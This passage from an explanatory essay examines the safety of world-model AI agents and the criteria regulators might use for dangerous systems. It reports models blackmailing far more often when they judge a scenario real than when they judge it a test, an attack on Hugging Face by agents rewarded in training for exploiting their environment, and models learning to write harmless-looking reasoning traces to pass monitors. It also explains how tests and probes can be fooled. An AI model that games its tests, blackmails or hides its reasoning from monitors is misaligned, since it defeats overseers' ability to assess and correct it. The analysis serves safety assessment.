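This argument leaves open that the problem can be solved, and Byrnes takes human kindness as evidence that a solution probably exists. He objects to the order of the research, because engineers who finish the world model and planner first could have a recipe for a capable agent before anyone knows how to give it acceptable goals. The argument is strongest for agents with very wide options and weaker for agents with few, such as a robot arm that can only move cups.

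### Leventov's additional critics

In *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, Leventov (2023) replies that engineers could monitor the balance between the agent's motives. An "Altruism Controller" would learn how much social and self-interested costs normally contribute to plans in each context. For example, saving power might reasonably determine how a robot moves its arm, while human wellbeing should usually matter more in its plan for the day. If a daily plan depended much more than usual on gaining resources, the controller would make the agent think again at a higher level or reconfigure the part that proposes plans.

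Leventov would add more critics to judge whether plans follow good practice in ethics, psychology, science and other fields. He admits that people disagree about these fields, that the controller might fail, and that the agent might tamper with it. He also isn't sure that a network could learn these fields by imitation. One commenter could not see, even vaguely, what code would implement the proposal.

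The controller could catch some bad plans that a single cost would miss. However, it would also be learned and would have to evaluate unfamiliar plans, which is the difficulty Byrnes describes. Several critics would offer more protection only if they didn't all make the same mistakes.

### Errors that a planner exploits

A similar problem can arise in the world model even if the costs are specified perfectly. Suppose an agent considers 1,000 plans that each have a true cost of 10, but the world model's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest estimate will be about 6.8 on average. With a million plans, it will be about 5.1, although the plan it belongs to is no better than the others. Searching more widely can therefore make the agent more confident without improving its plan. If some plans are dangerous, the search will also favour any whose danger the model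 fails to predict.

Ha and Schmidhuber reported an early example in their 2018 paper *World Models*. They trained a world model on a version of the video game Doom in which the player has to dodge fireballs, and trained a controller entirely inside that model. In one setting, the controller survived for an average of 2,086 steps inside the model but only 193 in the actual game, slightly fewer than the 210 steps averaged by random moves. It had found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from shooting or made their fireballs disappear.

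Ha and Schmidhuber reduced the problem by making the simulation more random, so that the controller couldn't rely on its flaws. At the best setting, the controller survived for 918 steps in the simulation and 1,092 in the real game. Adding more randomness than that made it worse at the real game.

Newer world models still make such mistakes. Tran cites an analysis of driving and robotics models in which cars changed direction for no physical reason and objects passed through barriers. She also describes an attack on driving simulators, published in February 2026. The attackers altered the spatial data that a model received, which made it generate videos with missing cars or misaligned lanes. Evaluators judged up to 55% of the targeted attacks successful, even though the videos still looked normal. Driving systems trained on the corrupted videos did about 20% worse at planning, so an attacker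 might be able to cause a crash without touching the car.

LeCun recommends using reinforcement learning only when a plan doesn't produce the predicted result, to correct the world model or the critic. That makes sense for mistakes an agent can recover from, but after an explosion in a chemical plant, the correction would come too late. Still, an agent with a poor world model will often fail at its own goals, so errors in the model are more likely to cause blunders of the kind Marcus fears than a successful takeover.

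### Policies inside the predictor

Anyone who inspects a world model for dangerous plans is assuming that the model only predicts. Vendrov warns that the world model or the configurator might learn an implicit policy, especially if engineers train the modules together. The configurator has to adjust the other modules to each task, so some joint training seems likely.

Training that rewarded the whole system for good scores might favour predictions that led to high-scoring actions, even when other predictions were more accurate. Suppose the search robot's table falsely listed a wall on a route that had earned the robot bad scores. The robot would avoid the route, and anyone reading the table would see a mistake about the corridor but not the preference that training had taught the robot.

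A more extreme possibility is a learned optimiser hidden inside the world model. In the comments on his own post, Byrnes calls this quite unlikely for model-based systems and thinks engineers could take effective precautions. Some people who replied to Vendrov agree, arguing that training is under less pressure to create a planner if the architecture already contains one. One of them objected that each module might still benefit from its own search. Nobody in either discussion had an experiment to settle the question.

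The separation can also fail in simpler ways. The actor might learn to propose plans that don't minimize the critic's estimates. In Mode-1, LeCun's agent doesn't use its cost module, so a guardrail can affect its behaviour only through the earlier plans it learned from. Some recent robot systems train prediction and action in the same network, which removes part of the separation that Vendrov relied on.

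### Who attaches the planner

Someone can use a predictor to pursue a goal even if the predictor has none. In a benign example that LeCun and Manyika discuss, a researcher with a model that predicts the properties of chemical compounds can specify a desired property and search for the steps that would produce it. The same procedure would work for a poison if the model covered the relevant chemistry.

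Bengio's Scientist AI would have the same weakness if its operators allowed unlimited questions. A user could list 1,000 possible actions, ask how likely each one was to achieve some aim, and carry out the most likely one. A short program could repeat this every minute. The combined system would then be an agent, even though the predictor still had no goals.

Open release adds to the difficulty, because anyone with a complete copy of the system could set λ to zero and keep the world model and the planner. AMI Labs plans to prioritise open-source code, according to Financial Express. LeCun argues that open systems are safer because more people examine them, and examination may well expose flaws in a guardrail.

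Tran considers three military uses:

- States currently need test facilities and decades of data to simulate advanced weapons credibly. A general world model might let less capable states do more with computing power and data.
- Drones that lose their GPS signal could use a richer internal picture of their surroundings to find their way.
- Attackers who get into an industrial control system often don't understand it well enough to cause a particular kind of damage. A model trained on industrial data might help them.

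The drone example is the most plausible in the near term, because navigation is close to what robots with world models already do. The weapons example needs more evidence, since Tran accepts that states would still have to validate their designs with real tests, and a model trained mainly on everyday video may have learned little about hypersonic flight. These uses don't depend on an AI system having bad goals. LeCun lists defence among the sectors where AMI Labs sees applications.

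Vendrov concludes that safety would depend mostly on how people deploy such agents, including how much power they give an agent and how carefully they check its plans. He cites a rule of thumb that every extra nine of reliability costs ten times as much. By that rule, improving a plan checker from 99% to 99.999% reliability would multiply its cost by 1,000, and a company whose competitors skipped the expense would be under pressure to skip it too.

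### Brain-like agents and language models

Byrnes thinks explicit world models could make the overall danger worse. In his 2025 essay series *Foom & Doom*, he argued that brain-like agents, which learn a world model and plan with it in pursuit of reward, would be much harder to align than language models. A language model gets much of its behaviour by imitating human text, so it picks up some human norms along with human skills. A brain-like agent would work out its own ways to get reward. Byrnes expects such an agent to treat people ruthlessly whenever that helps it get reward, unless engineers write a reward function that creates something like kindness.

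LeCun and Vendrov would answer that planning from explicit costs makes an agent easier to control. Its designers decide what it minimizes and can examine what it predicts, whereas they have to infer a language model's goals from its behaviour or activations. Byrnes partly agrees. He values knowing which data structure holds the world model, which holds the critic and how each learns, even if both are full of numbers that nobody can interpret. So the two sides could agree that explicit models are easier to study and still disagree about what goals the agents would have.

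The comparison has also become less clear as developers have used more reinforcement learning on language models. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack had earned rewards in training for exploiting its environment, which suggests that training a model to imitate people does not protect it from learning bad habits later. By Byrnes's reasoning, language models should become more dangerous as they depend more on reward. But the attack can't show whether a brain-like agent would have behaved worse, because it didn't involve one.

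### Assurance and testing

Zou (2026) argues in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that accurate prediction alone doesn't give safety engineers the evidence they need about what happens when their assumptions fail. For example, a driving model may have learned that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but its engineers also need to know how much visibility the car requires, whether its sensors can detect when conditions have become too bad, and what the car should do then. In current systems, the world model often doesn't include these assumptions and limits.

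LeCun's definition partly meets this objection, because he wants causal models that predict the results of interventions. But a model trained on how a robot's own actions affect a room may be unable to predict what happens when the robot's camera degrades. Zou does not think world-model research is misguided. The University of York, where she works, plans to follow her article with a proposal for causal world models that support safety arguments.

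Existing rules also leave gaps. According to Tran, a US Defense Department manual requires testers to evaluate AI-enabled systems under adversarial conditions, but does not address whether the simulated world used to train a system was trustworthy. The standards agency NIST wrote its profile of generative AI risks mainly with language models in mind. Aviation, medical and nuclear regulators each cover only some of the areas where world models may be used.

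Tran also worries that better world models could help agents recognize tests. In Anthropic's blackmail experiments, Claude blackmailed in 55.1% of cases when it concluded that the scenario was real and in 6.5% when it concluded that the scenario was a test. Those agents were text-based, so recognizing a test doesn't require an explicit world model. Tran suggests that regulators may have to rely more on monitors that can intervene while a system is running, and on recalls and legal liability afterwards.

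### Evidence from systems in use

Companies already use some explicit world models, but few of these test LeCun's safety claims. Tran reports that the driving company Wayve uses a generative model to create rare events, such as emergency braking, for training and testing its driving systems. This may make cars safer, but LeCun says world models should not be video generators, and a simulator used in training does not act as a guardrail while the car is driving.

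AMI Labs is partnered with the healthcare company Nabla, which expects an explicit, traceable internal state to give regulators an audit trail. Tran calls these capabilities a long-term aspiration. Alexandre LeBrun, the chief executive of AMI Labs, has said that the company is starting with fundamental research and so, unlike a typical start-up, cannot release a product in three months.

The robot experiments show that planning with a learned world model can work. However, the planner in DINO-WM, one of LeCun's main examples, minimizes only the distance to a target state, as RoboJEPA's does, so its success provides no evidence about guardrails. Experiments provide direct evidence that a learning system can exploit errors in its world model. The claims that the intrinsic cost could cause power-seeking, or that a predictor could contain hidden policies, still rest on arguments and on analogies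 with other systems.

Researchers could test part of the dispute with robots they already have. They could give a robot arm's planner a guardrail penalty for knocking over a vase, then let it search ten, a hundred and a thousand times as many plans. The arm would break fewer vases if the extra search mostly found safer routes, but more if it mostly found plans whose damage the world model failed to predict, even as the predicted penalties fell.

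## What an assessor of dangerous systems should examine

Experiments like that take time, so regulators and companies first have to decide which systems need them. They can choose based on a system's design and training, its capabilities, or the amount of computing power used to train it. These criteria pick out different systems, and each misses some that could do serious harm.

### Long-term planning agents

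Some agents may be impossible to test safely, because a realistic test of whether an agent would escape human control has to give it a chance to escape. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes barring developers from building "sufficiently capable" long-term planning agents. Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell co-wrote the paper.

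The ban covers systems that meet two conditions. First, the system must be a long-term planning agent. This means it is designed to produce plans and prefers whichever plan it expects to serve a given goal better over a long period, according to the definition an interviewer read out on the Center for AI Policy's podcast. Second, it must be "dangerously capable". Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, quotes the group as applying this label to any system whose developers used enough resources that it might have dangerous capabilities, so a regulator wouldn't have to observe those capabilities first.

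The definition doesn't mention a world model. An agent that expects one plan to work better than another must have some predictive information, but that information could be anywhere in the agent. On the podcast, Cohen's central example was a reinforcement-learning agent trained to do well over a long horizon, and such an agent could be model-free. The definition therefore covers more than the agents in his theoretical work, which, according to LawZero's *Michael Cohen*, plan explicitly with a learned world model.

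An agent with a very accurate world model could also fall outside the class. Cohen designed an agent that talks to a person in a sealed room and seeks only the reward it gets before the door opens. Its world model might predict how its actions would affect the whole universe, but the agent would have no reason to influence anything outside the room.

Cohen would also exempt systems that only imitate people. Predicting a writer's next word may take more intelligence than the writer used, but the resulting text advances a goal only about as well as the writer would have. He accepts that retraining might redirect this hidden ability towards another objective. In 2024 he described chatbots as an "unholy hybrid", technically reinforcement learners but capable mainly because they imitate human text. Developers have since relied more on reinforcement learning, so the exemption covers less of what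 they build.

Cohen admits that the ban would also cover harmless agents. He argues that nobody can yet tell them from the dangerous ones, and that regulators should relax the rule once somebody can. Whether it is reasonable to ban harmless agents in the meantime depends largely on how badly safety tests fail.

### Capability thresholds

The companies' own frameworks start from the harm a model could cause. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" threshold in cybersecurity, one below "Critical", needs security controls and safeguards against misuse.

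In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra became the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, this means that with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The threshold doesn't depend on how a model does this, so Block's lookup table would also cross it if its entries were good enough.

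OpenAI has handled some questions about agency separately. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) lists several "research" categories, including a model's ability to conceal its capabilities, evade safeguards or prevent a shutdown. The Decoder describes these as areas that researchers understand less well. This arrangement may change, since *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework.

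Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and two more closely related to dangerous agency. One of the latter covers AI systems that could plausibly sabotage their users in a way that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. A system meets this threshold only if it has extensive access to sensitive assets, people rely on it heavily, and it has a "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge", so the same model without that access would not qualify.

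The other threshold covers automated research. A model would cross it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. Doubling is a demanding standard, because if computing power and algorithms together normally produce a ninefold improvement in a year, twice the pace would mean an 81-fold improvement in the same time.

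### METR's time horizons

Company thresholds are partly matters of judgement, whereas METR produces a number. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long a task takes human experts if an AI model succeeds at it half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that researchers time people on each task, run the agents on the same tasks, and fit a curve to the results. In symbols, an agent's chance of success at a task that takes a person time t is

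p(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. For an agent with a horizon of 16 hours and a β of 1, the chance of success is 80% for tasks that take a person four hours, and 99% only for tasks of about ten minutes.

An intruder doesn't need 99% reliability if it can keep trying, but repeated attempts help less than the curve suggests. METR reports that GPT-5, which has a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at roughly a third of tasks of about that length and always failed at another third. A second attempt could have changed the result only on the remaining tasks.

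A long horizon is some evidence of foresight, since the typical multi-hour task involves debugging a system in which each fix reveals a new problem. But the measure covers a narrow range of work, almost all of it in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR (2026) reported in a January note on the metric's limitations that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen was about two minutes, as LeCun would probably have expected.

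METR's task suite also has too few long tasks to measure the best models reliably. When METR enlarged the suite in January 2026, it had 228 tasks, only 31 of which took people eight hours or more (METR, 2026). In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. Errors in the human times add to the uncertainty. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for them might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, but could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction. An assessor can conclude that these models handle long software tasks, but not that a model with a measured horizon of 30 hours is more capable than one with a horizon of 20.

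### Training compute and perplexity

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. This criterion measures the computation used in training, not the model's design or behaviour. Developers of models above the threshold have further obligations, such as providing technical documentation.

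Osogami gives a rule of thumb for language models, in which training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of training data. For Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁵,

more than three times the threshold. A regulator can make this calculation before anyone runs the model, and among networks of similar design, those with more training compute have tended to be more capable. Cohen suggested compute as one way to judge which long-term planners are dangerously capable, though he called it crude.

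The number doesn't change when a developer gives a finished model more time to think, tools or a search program. For this reason, Osogami would regulate how many actions an agent may take without human involvement. If experience shows that runs of up to T − 1 actions carry very little risk, a regulator could allow runs of T. A regulator can count actions even when nobody can observe the full state of the world. However, a single action might start a program that runs for days, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face left messages for one another, so a limit on each agent would not have limited the group.

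In late 2026 OpenAI proposed another measure. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* recommends using perplexity, alongside other evaluations, to set thresholds that the whole industry would share. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p(next token)).

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. A model that always gave the correct next token a probability of one eighth would have a perplexity of 8. Of these criteria, perplexity comes closest to measuring an implicit world model, at least if Sutskever is right that predicting text well requires a representation of the world. But a low perplexity can't show whether a model uses its predictions to pursue anything. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also accepts that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect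 improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published.

### Four systems, five criteria

The table applies these criteria and the explicit-world-model criterion to a chess engine, a robot arm like the one RoboJEPA controls, a leading language-model agent and a video generator.

| System | Plans with an explicit world model | Long-term planning agent | Company capability threshold | Long time horizon | EU compute threshold |
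|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine with search | Flagged | Only if a game counts as long term | Not flagged | Cannot attempt the tasks | Not flagged |
| Robot controller with a learned simulator | Flagged | Not flagged if it plans seconds ahead | Not flagged | Cannot attempt the tasks | Not flagged |
| Language-model agent | Not flagged by its design | Flagged if its training rewarded success at long tasks | Flagged for the strongest models | Flagged | Flagged for the largest models |
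| Video generator with no goals | Not flagged, because it has a predictor but no planner | Not flagged | Not flagged | Cannot attempt the tasks | Flagged if it is large and counts as general-purpose |

An assessor who looked only for explicit world models would investigate the chess engine and ignore the language-model agent. Yet of the four kinds of system, only language-model agents have broken into a company's computers. The chess engine would be a false positive because its model covers only the board. Even if a game counted as long term, Cohen's second condition would exclude the engine.

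The robot controller is probably a false alarm too while it moves cups around a laboratory. In a chemical plant, the same controller could cause a disaster by mispredicting the effect of turning a valve, and only the first criterion in the table would flag it. It has no expertise in weapons or hacking, and METR's tasks don't involve valves. By the rule of thumb for language models, a network with 8 billion parameters would need over 200 trillion training tokens to reach the EU threshold. Anthropic considers what a system can access, which suggests a remedy, but its sabotage threshold also requires some capacity for subterfuge, which the controller lacks.

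A very large video generator could become part of a dangerous system if someone connected it to a planner that searched its predictions. Flagging the generator alone for its compute looks like another false alarm, because it pursues no goals. Once it was connected to a planner, the assessor would have to examine the combined system, which might need no further training, so the training compute might not increase.

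The entries for the language-model agent depend most on details. A small model with good tools might fall below the compute threshold and still be an effective intruder. Whether an agent counts as a long-term planning agent depends on its training, which outsiders may be unable to inspect. For example, a regulator using Cohen's definition would have needed to know about the rewards behind the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI established only afterwards.

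### How criteria go out of date

A 2022 law regulating every system that plans with an explicit world model would have covered MuZero and, later, the robot controllers, but not the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Developers could also have taken their systems out of this category without making them any safer. An engineer can delete Dreamer's next-state predictor after training, and ACG-WAM drops its predictor before the robot runs. An agent could even enter the category in the middle of a task, as GPT-6 Astra did when it wrote a program to predict the patrols in a game.

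Osogami describes an agent that, like LeCun's, trains itself to carry out its plans as habits. An inspector could reach opposite conclusions about such an agent before and after this training, even if its behavior barely changed. Cohen's definition should stay useful for longer because it refers to plans, expectations and goals rather than to particular components. But its reference to what designers intended would be a problem if training produced a planner they did not intend, like the one in the Sokoban agent.

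Behavioural measures go out of date as well. In METR's original paper, the best models had a time horizon of about 110 minutes, and little more than a year later a model had reached the limit of an enlarged test suite. METR could see this happening because models were completing too many of its hardest tasks. Assessors who classify systems by architecture get no such warning, because systems can still fit the categories after developers have moved on to different designs.

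### Models that recognise a test

Cohen warned on the podcast that tricking an agent into revealing its intentions will work until an agent sees through the trick. Researchers could publish hundreds of papers showing that a test worked on the most advanced systems of the day, but those results would be irrelevant to the first system that recognised the test.

The rates from Anthropic's 2025 blackmail experiments, 55.1% when Claude thought the scenario was real and 6.5% when it thought it was a test, suggest how far this could distort a result. Suppose they held in general and a model recognised 90% of an assessor's tests. The assessor would measure a blackmail rate of

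0.9 × 6.5% + 0.1 × 55.1% ≈ 11%,

while the rate in situations that the model took to be real would be five times higher. If a later version recognised 99% of tests, the measured rate would fall to 7%, and the assessor might congratulate the developers on a safer model.

The difference between the two rates doesn't prove that recognising the test caused the better behaviour. The runs in which the model believed the scenario was real may have differed in other ways, or the decision to blackmail may have come first and led the model to conclude that the scenario was real. An experiment that changes only the model's belief would be better evidence.

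Gurnee and his colleagues came close to this in 2026 when they removed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being tested, which raised its blackmail attempts from none to 13 in 180 runs. An assessor without that method might discard the runs in which the unmodified model wrote that it was being tested. The remaining 52 or so runs contained no blackmail, so the model would still have had a perfect score. But the model may sometimes represent a run as a test without writing that it is one, and then reading its reasoning is not enough to find the affected runs.

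The models may simply have treated fictional scenarios differently, rather than behaving well in order to pass. Either way, the assessor has much the same problem, because the score describes behaviour in situations that look like tests. Anthropic does not guarantee that it will always be able to make a strong case against sabotage, partly because AI may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". OpenAI's test in which GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its authorised target needs the same check, since a model that recognised the test could get a perfect score without being safer.

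### Combining tests with inspection

A probe of a network's internals can miss a structure, as linear probes did in Othello-GPT until researchers labelled the squares differently. It can also find a structure that the network never uses, like the planned rhymes in most of the models that Ma and Rui tested. A probe that finds nothing is therefore only weak evidence that the structure is absent. If a probe finds something worrying, the assessor should alter that structure and check whether the network's behaviour changes before anyone acts on the finding.

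Using both methods helps because they tend to err for different reasons. Suppose one agent in 100 would attack its operators if it could, and a test flags 90% of these agents but also wrongly flags 5% of the others. An agent that passes has about a 1 in 940 chance of being dangerous. If it also passes a second test that is equally accurate and makes unrelated errors, the chance falls to about 1 in 8,900. If both tests flag the agent, the chance that it is dangerous is 77%, compared with 15% if only one test is used and flags it.

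The calculation is invalid if the errors are related. An agent that recognises one behavioural test will probably recognise the next, so ten passes may provide little more evidence than one. Inspecting the network can help because recognising a test doesn't automatically hide what the network represents. This advantage may disappear if developers train a model to produce harmless-looking probe results. Similarly, when developers penalised bad reasoning, models learned to write harmless-looking traces.

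An assessor who looked only at Sonnet 4.5's behaviour would have seen a perfect score and suspected that the model had recognised the test. The intervention provided evidence for that suspicion. To get similar evidence from behaviour, the assessor would have had to invent a more convincing scenario, without being sure that it had convinced the model.

Anthropic plans to include this kind of work in its alignment assessments and publish the findings in reports that at least one outside expert reviews. OpenAI wants the first of its proposed shared thresholds to depend on whether people can still monitor a model, because its models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. A company could meet such a requirement with written reasoning, readable activations or both, without giving the model a separate world model.

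An assessor with limited time should probably start with what the system can reach and whether its training rewarded it for pursuing distant goals. These facts are fairly easy to establish if the developer cooperates, and they distinguish a robot that moves cups from an agent that has a company's passwords. The assessor should then run behavioural tests that change what the agent's actions achieve, as with the mouse and the cheese, to see whether the agent adapts or repeats a habit. Inspection is slow and needs a specific question, such as whether a good score depends on the model recognising the test. If the score does depend on that, the assessor should treat it as missing data rather than as a pass.
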